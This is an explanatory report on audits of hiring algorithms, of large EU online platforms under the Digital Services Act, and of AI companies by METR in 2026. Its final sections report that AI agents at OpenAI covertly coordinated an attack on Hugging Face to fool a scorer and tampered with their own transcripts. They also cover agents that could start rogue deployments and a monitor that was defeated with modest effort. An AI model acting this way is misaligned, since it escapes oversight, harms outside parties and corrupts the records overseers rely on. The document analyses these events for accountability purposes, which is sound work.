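The audits also leave out age and disability. In 2023, the federal employment commission settled the first US case over algorithmic hiring bias, which involved software that automatically rejected older applicants. An audit under Local Law 144 could have missed this. Adding age groups would be easy if employers had the data. Disability would be harder to add, because many applicants don't disclose it and the groups would be tiny. An auditor would learn more by checking, for example, whether a blind applicant can complete the test with a screen reader.

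Finally, the audit may not reflect how the employer uses the scores. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.0. But the employer interviews only the 20 people with the highest scores, and 15 of them are men. The selection rates are 15 percent for men and 5 percent for women, a ratio of 0.33. To catch this, an auditor would have to calculate the ratio at the cut-off the employer used, separately for each job.

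Wright and colleagues suggest that a better law could set a minimum impact ratio, even an arbitrary one. With groups as small as 40, some fair tools would fall below the minimum by chance, and employers would have to give them up. Requiring statistical significance as well would prevent most of those mistakes, but small employers would then hardly ever fail. A minimum would also give every employer a stronger reason to decide that its tool isn't covered. The researchers' other main proposal should therefore come first. Under it, the law would cover any tool that reduces applicants to a score or ranking, however much weight the employer claims to give it.

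## Yearly audits of large online platforms in the European Union

The European Union requires the largest online platforms to open their data, software and offices to an auditor every year, whereas New York's auditors depend on whatever data an employer or vendor will give them. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022, has special rules for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission, the EU's executive, decides which services these rules cover. They include Facebook, TikTok and AliExpress, and in August 2026 the Commission added Roblox, Reddit and ChatGPT, which it classes as a search engine (Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*). The Commission can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*.

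Several of the duties that auditors check concern algorithms. A platform must:

- explain the main parameters of its recommender system (the software that chooses what each user sees) and let users switch between any options it offers (Article 27);
- offer at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling the user (Article 38);
- handle reports of illegal content promptly, diligently and objectively (Article 16);
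- publish the accuracy and error rates of its automated moderation (Articles 15 and 42);
- assess every year the risks that its service poses to society, and reduce them (Articles 34 and 35).

### The platform hires the auditor

Article 37 requires platforms to be audited at least once a year at their own expense (Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*). The platform chooses the auditing firm, but the firm must not have sold it other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do so for 12 months after the audit. The fee can't depend on the result, and the platform must change firms after ten consecutive years with the same one.

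*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets detailed rules for these audits. Even a one-off test of a platform's moderation software counts as a non-audit service, but a firm that audits the platform's accounts can also do the DSA audit. Before the audit starts, the platform gives the auditor a description of its controls, the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance, and an explanation of its algorithms. The auditor can then request any data needed for the audit, including personal data, and access to staff, premises, contractors and testing environments. The platform may not influence the auditor's choice of methods.

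The auditor must reach reasonable assurance on each duty and give one of three conclusions. "Positive" means the platform complied. "Positive with comments" means it complied, but the auditor suggests improvements or has remarks on the platform's benchmarks. "Negative" means it did not comply. An auditor who can't reach reasonable assurance must explain why. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative.

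The auditor also recommends changes unless the opinion is positive. The platform then has one month to write an implementation report. It may reject a recommendation but must justify this and describe what it will do instead. It must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it.

### How audit risk determines the amount of testing

Audit risk is the chance that the auditor reaches the wrong conclusion. The Commission's rules tell auditors to consider three components for every duty but give no formula. Financial auditors traditionally multiply them:

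> Audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance of a breach given the nature of the service, before counting any controls. Control risk is the chance that the platform's own controls fail to catch and correct the breach. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor also misses it. The auditor can change only detection risk, by testing more or less.

Suppose an auditor is examining software that removes posts, and will accept a 5 percent audit risk. The software has to understand slang in 24 languages, so the auditor puts the inherent risk of a serious problem at 80 percent. The platform's staff recheck some removals, and the auditor thinks they would overlook such a problem half the time. The detection risk can then be at most 0.05 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5) = 12.5 percent.

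To turn this into an amount of work, the auditor decides that wrong removals are a serious problem if they reach 1 percent of the total. The last column of the table gives the number of random removals to check so that, if 1 percent were wrong, the chance of finding no errors would be no higher than the permitted detection risk:

| The platform's controls | Control risk | Highest detection risk | Removals to check |
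|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 20% | 31% | 116 |
| Moderate | 50% | 12.5% | 207 |
| Unreliable | 100% | 6.25% | 276 |

An auditor who trusts the platform's controls can do less than half the work of one who doesn't. But the percentages in the formula are judgements, so a guess can look like a measurement. An auditor under pressure to finish could justify a small sample by rating the controls as strong.

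KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found no platform whose controls over recommender systems were mature enough for auditors to rely on them alone. Auditors also have to test an algorithm directly if they have reasonable doubts about what the platform tells them.

### What 300 clean decisions prove

An auditor who assumes the worst about both inherent risk and control risk sets each at 100 percent, which leaves a detection risk of 5 percent. The auditor then needs to check 299 decisions, and can round this up to 300. If 300 randomly drawn decisions contain no failures, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 percent.

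If 1 percent of all decisions were wrong, each randomly drawn decision would have a 99 percent chance of being right. The chance of drawing 300 right ones in a row would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or 4.9 percent. A failure rate of 1 percent or more would produce a clean sample less than one time in twenty. For other sample sizes, dividing 3 by the number of decisions sampled gives a good approximation of the limit.

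One failure among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6 percent. An auditor who wants to allow for one failure and keep the limit below 1 percent needs a sample of 473, and should decide this before looking at the results.

The sample can be this small even if the platform makes billions of decisions, but a 1 percent error rate would still mean many wrong decisions. TikTok labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, about 70 percent of them automatically (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*). If an auditor checked 300 of those labels and found no errors, about 1 percent of the total, or roughly 750,000, could still be wrong. The sample also couldn't include AI-generated videos that TikTok failed to label. To find those, the auditor would have to sample unlabelled videos.

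A low overall error rate can hide a high error rate in a small group. If 1 percent of a platform's decisions concern posts in Maltese, a sample of 300 will contain about three of them. Even if the software gets one Maltese post in five wrong, the auditor has about an even chance of seeing no mistakes. Applying the 1 percent limit separately to each of the EU's 24 official languages would take 7,200 decisions. The European Commission tells auditors to consider personalisation, minors and vulnerable groups when they draw a sample, and to justify the sample's size in the report. It also forbids the platform to interfere with the selection, since 300 decisions picked by the platform would not be reliable evidence about the rest.

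The result applies only to the version and period that the auditor sampled. If the platform replaced its software halfway through the year, 150 error-free decisions from each version would put each failure rate below about 2 percent, but would provide no evidence about a third version released after the audit. Someone also has to judge whether each removal was correct. If the auditor uses the platform's own manual for moderators, an error-free sample shows that the software follows the manual, but the manual may be wrong.

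### One duty in TikTok's first audit

Article 27(3) requires a platform that offers several ways of ordering recommendations to let users choose one and change it at any time, directly from the screen where the recommendations appear. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared how auditors checked compliance with this duty at four platforms in the first round of audits, which covered August 2023 to June 2024.

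The accounting firm KPMG audited TikTok. Its criterion required that the setting exist and that using it change what the recommender system did throughout the period. KPMG reported that it could not confirm the second requirement because it lacked "sufficient evidence to assess all the changes made" to the system. Solarova and colleagues count this among TikTok's negative conclusions.

EY, another large accounting firm, audited the other three platforms and gave them positive conclusions. For YouTube, it compared recommendations before and after changing the options and concluded that the user's choice had an influence, but did not report how large it was. For Facebook and Instagram, it checked that the setting was available and easy to reach, and the two reports are worded almost identically.

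KPMG therefore asked the hardest question and gave the worst result. Solarova and colleagues object that auditors who admitted the limits of their evidence gave negative conclusions, while unsupported claims led to positive ones. The researchers read only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential annexes may describe better tests. Still, a reader comparing the published opinions could easily conclude that TikTok's setting worked less well than Facebook's, which the quoted findings do not support. Under the Commission's rules, "negative" is supposed to mean that the platform broke the rule, but KPMG seems instead to have been unable to reach a conclusion.

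To satisfy KPMG's criterion, TikTok would have needed a dated log of changes to the recommender system, and KPMG would have needed to test the setting after each important change. Solarova and colleagues recommend testing with automated accounts that imitate users. For example, an auditor could set up three accounts that watch the same cooking videos and then turn off personalisation on one. If the next 100 recommendations include 60 and 57 cooking videos on the unchanged accounts but 12 on the third, the setting clearly has an effect. Recommendations vary even between identical users, so the auditor needs two unchanged accounts to measure that variation. However, details such as session length can change the result, and an automated account may not behave much like a person.

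It is still safer than relying on TikTok's explanations of its recommendations. In earlier research that Solarova and colleagues cite, TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34 percent of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented.

### Results of the first two rounds

EY, KPMG and Deloitte carried out 17 of the 19 audits in the first round, according to Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* KPMG's analysis covers that round and the next:

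| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Audit reports | 19 | 23 |
| Reports with a negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |
| Conclusions on single duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Conclusions on single duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Conclusions on single duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

Compact's *From regulation to reality* counts 18 negative reports in the first round instead of 16, probably because it includes two in which the auditor gave no overall opinion.

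The overall opinion is nearly useless for comparing platforms, because a single negative conclusion makes it negative. If an auditor judged 60 duties and each had an independent 6 percent chance of a negative conclusion, about 98 percent of platforms would get a negative overall opinion. In the second round of audits, only Stripchat, a pornography site, received a fully positive one.

The conclusions on individual duties are more informative, and they seem to show that compliance improved. But the three shares, which add up to 100 percent in both years, leave out the duties on which auditors reached no conclusion. If one auditor finds a breach and the next declines to judge the same duty, the share of negative conclusions falls even if the platform has changed nothing. KPMG also audits platforms, so it has some interest in reporting steady progress.

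The second-round results for the duties most closely tied to recommendations and societal risk were:

| Duty | Positive | With comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the recommender system (27.1) | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Let users change its options (27.3) | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Offer an option without profiling (38.1) | 77% | 18% | 0% | 5% |
| Assess risks to society (34.1) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
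| Reduce those risks (35.1) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

A year earlier, between 13 and 25 percent of the conclusions on recommender systems had been negative. Auditors still commented that many platforms do not explain how much weight they give each parameter. For example, a user might learn that TikTok considers both watch time and likes, but not which matters more.

Platforms did worse on moderation. The share of negative conclusions rose from 15 to 43 percent on the duty to tell people promptly what the platform decided about their reports and how they can contest it, but fell from 36 to 14 percent on how platforms process the reports. Auditors also found transparency reports that omitted accuracy and error rates for automated moderation, or did not give them for each language. Without figures for each language, outsiders can't tell whether the software is less accurate in Maltese than in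 English.

### Duties that auditors declined to judge

Most gaps in the audit results are due to the Commission's own investigations. In the first round, EY gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's duties and KPMG gave none on six of TikTok's, including the main duties to assess and reduce risks to society (Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*). Their industry group, the European Contact Group, had advised auditors to withhold conclusions in many cases where the Commission was already investigating. The stated reason was that the Commission might have important evidence the auditor had not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them.

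Holznagel argues that Article 37 does not let auditors skip a duty because the Commission is investigating it. The rules do allow auditors to give no conclusion when the evidence is insufficient, so their position has some support. But EY wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully and had not limited EY's work. An auditor with full access can report what the evidence shows and warn that the Commission may know more. An investigation is also a good reason to raise the estimate of inherent risk, which should lead to more testing.

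In the first round, the consulting firm FTI audited X, formerly Twitter, and gave negative conclusions on its risk assessment and its measures to reduce risk, although the European Commission was investigating both. FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system and moderation affected risks to society. X's policy was to leave borderline posts up but show them to fewer people. X treated this policy purely as a safeguard, whereas FTI expected it to consider the harm that those posts might still do.

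X refused to follow the recommendations, citing the investigation and the risk that the Commission would disagree with FTI. It then hired BDO, a member of the European Contact Group, and BDO gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation. Of the 19 platforms that had been through two rounds, only X and AliExpress had changed auditors. The ten-year limit does not stop a platform from dropping a critical auditor after one year. X may have had other reasons for the change, however, and EU rules on financial audits require companies to change auditors periodically.

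The Commission has since found breaches in areas on which auditors gave no opinion. In the first round, KPMG gave no opinion on how AliExpress, a Chinese online marketplace, assessed and reduced risks. In 2026 the Commission fined AliExpress €550 million after finding that its system for detecting illegal products "did not work properly" and that sellers could avoid product checks by listing goods in the wrong category (datalawgy, in *DSA tracker #10*). A random sample of all listings might have revealed both faults, but a sample taken only from the categories that AliExpress checked would have missed the second.

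In a similar case, the Commission's preliminary view is that TikTok failed to assess how infinite scroll, autoplay and its highly personalised recommender system could encourage compulsive use, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. KPMG had declined to judge that risk assessment in the first round of audits. Auditors can criticise this kind of design. In the second round, for example, an auditor gave one platform a negative conclusion under a different duty, the ban on manipulative design, partly because of its infinite scroll.

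In both cases the auditor gave no opinion, so neither is an example of an audit approving something that the Commission later found unlawful. EY's first audit of Facebook may be a closer example. Campaigners complained that users who wanted Facebook's option without profiling had to keep choosing it, and Holznagel notes that EY did not mention the problem. The complaint reflects the campaigners' reading of Article 38, not a finding by the Commission.

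### Who writes the benchmarks

EY could overlook the resetting option because it checked Facebook against the text of the law, which doesn't specify how long a user's choice must last. Where Meta, Facebook's owner, had its own definition of a term, EY used that as well. Under their contract, EY would give no opinions on legal interpretation, and EY's report assigned Meta responsibility for "defining ambiguous terms". For example, the DSA requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post obviously illegal content. Facebook's threshold started at seven violations in a year, which led to a 24-hour block. Holznagel calls this surprisingly lenient, but EY did not challenge it.

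Critics also say that auditors relied too much on company documents. To check YouTube's risk assessment, EY inspected YouTube's scoring criteria and its reasons for each score, apparently without assessing the risks itself. EY stated that it gave no assurance "on the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". In *Beyond Self-Reporting*, Zornetta (2026) examined audit reports on 19 platforms and search engines and found significant problems in how auditors verified what platforms disclose.

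Auditors defend themselves by saying that the law gave them very little to measure against. KPMG attributes the many comments on risk assessments to the broad and subjective duties in Articles 34 and 35, and asks for more guidance. In its rules, the Commission also tells auditors to base their criteria on the platform's benchmarks. Holznagel replies that this instruction can only mean using compatible metrics, because otherwise auditors would check compliance with the company's reading of the law instead of the law itself.

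The rules are unclear about what auditors should conclude when they doubt a platform's own benchmarks. The introduction says that if the platform complies according to those benchmarks, the conclusion should be "positive with comments". But the binding part reserves that conclusion for platforms that have complied with the legal duty, so an auditor who thinks a benchmark is too weak to meet the law can't honestly use it. The Commission wrote both passages and could settle the matter with a short clarification.

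A platform may also have no benchmark to give its auditor. The digital rights group EFF found nothing in TikTok's risk report to indicate when TikTok considers a risk successfully reduced. An auditor then has to propose a standard or avoid the question. For example, to decide whether X's terms were in "clear, plain, intelligible" language, FTI ran readability tests and published the scores it was looking for. X could dispute those scores, but both sides knew what standard FTI had used.

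Publishing benchmarks has been useful even when auditors accepted them. People outside Facebook could criticise its seven-violation threshold only because the audit report revealed it.

Outside benchmarks are starting to appear. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors, which cover recommender systems as well as age checks. They are not binding, but Scott and Jahangir found that most companies compared their practices with them in the third round of reports. Some of those reports were still unpublished on December 1, 2026. Platforms may not act even when benchmarks improve. FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, and Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its users, arguing that this would threaten adults' privacy and push people to less safe sites.

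ChatGPT's first audit will test these methods on a system that changes unusually often. The audited period begins four months after the Commission notifies a company that its service is on the list, and the auditor has a year from then to finish, so ChatGPT's report is due by about the end of 2027. Under the Commission's rules, which already mention chat functions based on large language models, auditors must check the company's controls before deciding how much to test. If OpenAI releases five versions during the period, as it did with GPT-4o in about a year, a sample of 300 answers would contain about 60 from each. Even if none of the 60 failed, the auditor could conclude only that the version's failure rate was below about 5 percent.

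## What METR could and could not establish at AI companies in 2026

Outsiders who examined the leading AI companies in 2026 usually saw only what the companies chose to show them, whereas auditors of large online platforms have a legal right of access to data, staff and offices. METR, a non-profit that studies whether AI systems could cause a catastrophe by acting on their own, did some of the most thorough examinations and was unusually frank about the terms it worked under. It reviewed one argument by Anthropic, assessed risks at four companies, and investigated an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on another company.

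METR has been wary of the word "audit". In a statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it wrote that nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, and called its early work on those models informal pilots.

The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, lists three functions for outside assessors in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). They can confirm the developer's own tests and reasoning, test a model with different methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks, for example in biology. The Forum says this work complements internal safety processes but does not replace them. It also says developers may bring in assessors "at the times and depths" most likely to produce useful results, so the developer decides when assessments happen and how deep they go.

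### A survey of 16 employees

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. It concentrated on AI research, the field it understands best, and treated it as an early warning for the others. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covers only this argument. From March 6 to April 27, METR conducted what the Forum calls a holistic review, checking whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

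Anthropic's evidence was thin and came mainly from a survey of 16 employees. Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of the company's autonomy tests that the tests could no longer rule out dangerous abilities. The key survey question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". It covered estimates of both 1 percent and 45 percent, so even a unanimous result would have been compatible with a chance of almost one in two.

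Five of the 16 employees first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR worried that employees might feel pressure to give a safer answer in a conversation, though it had no sign that this had happened. Anthropic also followed up only on answers that implied a high risk. If any of the other 11 employees had misread the question, nobody would have found out, so the corrections could only make the model look safer.

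METR also criticised the survey's wording because one table asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Randomised trials with software developers had led it to doubt that people can judge how AI affects their own work.

Its other objections would apply even to a perfect survey. AI could speed up research enormously without automating all of it, for example by doing the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction. Anthropic also gave no argument for treating AI research as an early warning for other fields. METR thought this assumption was probably right but lacked the expertise in biology and cybersecurity to check it.

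METR saw more than the public did. Anthropic gave it the survey questions, an internal review of the Risk Report, and some results from monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up the company's research. METR also reused material from its March review of the Sabotage Risk Report, another Anthropic document about the same model. For that review, METR (2026) had received the full text, including five passages missing from the public version, and answers to more than two dozen questions. But METR saw only summaries of the conversations with the five employees.

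METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but not with its argument, and would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It relied instead on its own tests of the model and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without a credible report that it had automated a dangerous field. That record is good evidence about the model, but nobody had it when Anthropic released the model, so it doesn't remove the need for stronger evidence before release.

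### Why there are two versions of the review

On April 27, METR gave Anthropic two versions of its review. METR based the original on the Risk Report as it stood that day and the updated version on how it expected the report to look after corrections.

The most important correction concerned Anthropic's statement that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. Anthropic then told METR that one of the five employees it had contacted never directly answered the question. In fact, 15 people put the chance below 50 percent and one gave no clear answer. METR called this a significant issue in its original review. The updated version mentions it only in a footnote and an appendix, and its summary finds no fault with how Anthropic presented the evidence. METR also dropped a minor complaint that the Risk Report had left out the word "modest" when describing the software improvements.

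In its updated review, METR graded a text that did not yet exist, though it is sensible to let a company correct its mistakes. METR promised a further update if Anthropic's changes turned out to be materially different, and it advises readers to use the original review. That is good advice, because anyone deciding how far to trust Anthropic's next risk report would want to know that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a reassuring one.

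Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could redact sensitive information or veto the whole review, but it did neither. It had let METR say publicly that a review was under way, which would have made a veto harder to hide. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but no veto.

Anthropic can also go without an outside review. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust that helps govern the company had the authority to request one for the August 2026 Risk Report but had not done so.

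### Four companies and a silent exit

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people's knowledge or permission. The assessment covered February 16 to March 16, 2026, and was not tied to a product launch. This avoids one form of portfolio blindness, since an assessment tied to a launch can miss a company's most capable model if the public has never used it.

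Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. Each also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress. METR also ran its own tests, and its *Progress Report* (2026) mentions eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. A METR researcher also spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its agents, and disabled or fooled it with modest effort, though METR thought current models would find doing so very hard.

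METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. It did not think they could hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it running if the company made shutting it down a priority. It expected this to change within months.

The evidence for the different parts of this conclusion varies in quality. METR tested the models' abilities itself. For monitoring, it relied heavily on what the companies told it, and its own researcher tried to defeat the system from inside only at Anthropic. The evidence on motive included 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. These came from public documents, METR's tests and private reports by the companies. The incidents show that such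 behaviour happens but not how often, and a company that kept better records or was more candid would have added more.

METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report, which the companies had no right to approve. This was an improvement on some of METR's earlier arrangements. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits after reading their comments.

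Any company could leave the pilot silently, for any reason, until it approved the use of its non-public information. If six companies had joined and the two with the worst monitoring had left, the public would have read a report on four companies without knowing that two others had taken part. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the agreement would have kept it hidden. Job applicants in New York have the same problem when an employer pays for a bias audit and then declines to post it.

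The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR therefore puts a redaction statement at the front of its reports. In this report, it states that no company removed anything important to METR's conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise. This is more useful than blacked-out text alone, because METR has read what was removed, but it still depends on METR's judgement of what matters. METR says the companies also removed some interesting details that supported its main claims, and that it did not flag these removals.

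METR wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". METR needs good relations with the companies, and it says this affected the silent exit option and how hard it fought redactions. One reader commented under METR's post that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, which a customer choosing between two developers would have wanted.

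### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. Agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own agents were responsible, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI then asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, for an outside analysis.

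Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood did the work, which they describe in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions:

- Which models took part, and was OpenAI using them internally or only testing them?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did the agents do, and in what order?
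- How did they reason?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- How did they work together?
- Did the nature of the ExploitGym test contribute?

OpenAI asked for the last question to be included. The question was fair, since the test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs are impossible to break in the intended way, which gave agents assigned those programs a reason to look for ways to cheat. But the list had no question about how OpenAI's training had contributed, so a reader could learn much more about the test's flaws than about the model's.

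OpenAI also chose the dates, June 26 to July 13. Almost all the data came from July 7 or later, and Forlini gives the scope as July 7 to 13. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May and kept compromising OpenAI's own systems after July 13, but both were out of scope. The company's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat were also out of scope.

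The team spent six days at OpenAI in three visits between July 29 and August 16. Only the first visit was originally planned. OpenAI invited the team back after METR raised questions about how OpenAI had put the data together and pointed out gaps.

The extra visits gave METR much better evidence. At first it had about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI had found them by searching for signs of the intrusion, a method likely to miss agents that used the message board but never took part in the attack. For the third visit, OpenAI added every transcript that matched a simple search for use of the main board. METR ended up with about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. It also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

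METR then tested whether the collection was complete by drawing 100 messages at random and looking for the agent that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its collection were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. By the arithmetic used for platform audits, a sample of 100 supports a figure above 95 percent with 95 percent confidence only if at most one message has no match. Because parts of many transcripts were missing, METR estimated that the collection contained a little over 90 percent of the activity itself. Few of the audits in New York or Brussels include a check like this, which is a good way to find out whether a company has handed over everything relevant.

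The agents had also altered small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts, and an investigator can't fully trust a record that the agents under investigation were able to change.

Before the engagement began, METR had published a list of what a thorough investigation would need, which The Decoder summarises. It had asked for much more than it got:

| What METR wanted | What it got at OpenAI |
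|---|---|
| To run all the models involved | No access to the main model, which accounted for about 95 percent of the agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, some with parts missing |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Out of scope |
| Ideally, retraining without parts of the data | Out of scope |

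OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the main model after the attack and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. That may have been a sensible safety measure, but it prevented METR from checking whether the model would do the same thing again, or something worse, in a slightly different situation. METR had acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months while a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner, and the August report does the narrower job well.

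OpenAI published its own 37-page report on the same day. METR had not seen it beforehand and did not check its claims, including the explanation, found only in that report, of why the company's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test. Forlini notes that OpenAI left out the prompt it had given the agents, but METR reported that the instructions clearly limited each agent to one intended method, so the agents had not misunderstood an open-ended task.

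### When AI agents do most of the reading

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so three people could not read them in six days. They gave most of the analysis to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the agents produced well over a thousand pages. METR took no fee, but it accepted free use of the model worth about $400,000. OpenAI also raised the team's usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

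METR calls these agents "often-unreliable". One overlooked a large amount of data when making an early chart, and the team didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and the summary didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive.

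GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR used in its analysis, was not an independent analyst because it had also taken part in the attack, accounting for about 5 percent of the agents involved. METR saw no case of the model lying in the analysis but was not confident that it would have noticed one. Readers on LessWrong, a discussion forum that carried the report as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, asked whether METR could have used another company's model. Repeating even part of the analysis with another developer's model would have revealed some of the errors.

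This weakness affects the report's finding about the agents' motives. METR found that the agents already knew how to produce answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Media accounts had commonly described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's answers. Analysis agents labelled the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour, and found an interest in the scorer in 97 cases and in solutions or other agents' records in 89. When they had to choose one main motive, they chose the scorer in about 60 percent of cases and the other motive in about 30 percent. These percentages are rough, because METR had no time to inspect the labels closely and considered the two motives hard to separate. The finding itself is probably right, since METR also traced messages and read excerpts that support it.

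METR checked some of the agents' work by hand. A future team could do this systematically by drawing a random sample of the agents' factual claims and publishing the error rate. Each check might take hours because the transcripts are so long, which is a reason to plan for more than six days. But METR is right that nobody could have done a similar investigation in the same time without AI.

### Four levels of assurance

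The AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 are meant to tell readers how far they can rely on an assessment of a frontier developer:

| Level | Time | Access | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, plus some internal information about it | The auditor found no glaring problems but relied heavily on what the company said |
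| 2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the system's inner workings, logs, records of decisions, and interviews across the company | The auditor relied mainly on direct evidence and could find negligence, but probably not sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years | All models, and any system, process or decision | The conclusion is very likely true, and most concealment would come to light |
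| 4, very high | Continuous | Full access for several independent teams, with tamper-evident logs and checks on the hardware | The conclusion should hold even if the company tries hard to deceive the auditors |

At level 1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, the auditor might repeat the company's own tests and confirm that the company followed its release rules. At level 3, the auditor would watch all major training runs as they happened, and someone other than the company would have to fund the audit.

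Brundage and colleagues very loosely estimate the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for level 1, $1 million or more for level 2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible. Three METR employees co-wrote the paper, so METR helped design the scale that others may now use to judge it.

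METR's review of Anthropic's argument belongs at the bottom of level 1. The review took about seven weeks, which is long enough, but METR mostly read documents and accepted Anthropic's summaries of the key conversations. METR had tested Opus 4.6 for other purposes but ran no new tests for the review. The review's narrow scope also limits what it can support, since METR did not examine, for example, the Risk Report's sections on chemical and biological weapons.

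The Frontier Risk Report is near the top of level 1. It covered whole companies instead of single products, which is typical of level 2, and one METR researcher's weeks of testing inside Anthropic produced direct evidence of the kind level 2 requires. But METR could not demand records, and it had to rely on the companies' word for much of what it wrote about monitoring. The testing at Anthropic also can't raise the level for Google, Meta or OpenAI.

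The OpenAI investigation is harder to place because Brundage and colleagues designed the scale to rate confidence about a company's risks, and this investigation was about a single event. As an assessment of OpenAI, it is level 1. Its 1,300 transcripts are better direct evidence than that level requires, but six days is far too short for level 2, and the team could not examine safeguards or decisions. Its account of what the agents did over a few days in July deserves more confidence than level 1 implies. The cost estimates don't fit well either, since the free computing alone was worth as much as a typical level 1 engagement.

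The investigation also suggests that the scale should require tamper-evident logs even at level 1 for companies with agents like OpenAI's. The scale reserves these logs for level 4, as a defence against companies that cheat, but an honest company's agents can also alter transcripts. OpenAI's agents had changed some of theirs, although the company cooperated and METR saw no sign that it had removed anything.

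### Who set the terms

Several commenters on LessWrong thought the investigation was far too limited. One complained about the small team, the short list of questions and the lack of access to the main model. Another wrote that it "cannot be called an independent report in any sense", because OpenAI could redact it and refuse to invite METR next time. This commenter praised the researchers but blamed OpenAI for imposing strict terms while taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash in the United States, with a law to compel companies if necessary.

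OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's public report except the general scope and terms of the engagement. It removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and METR made some changes in response.

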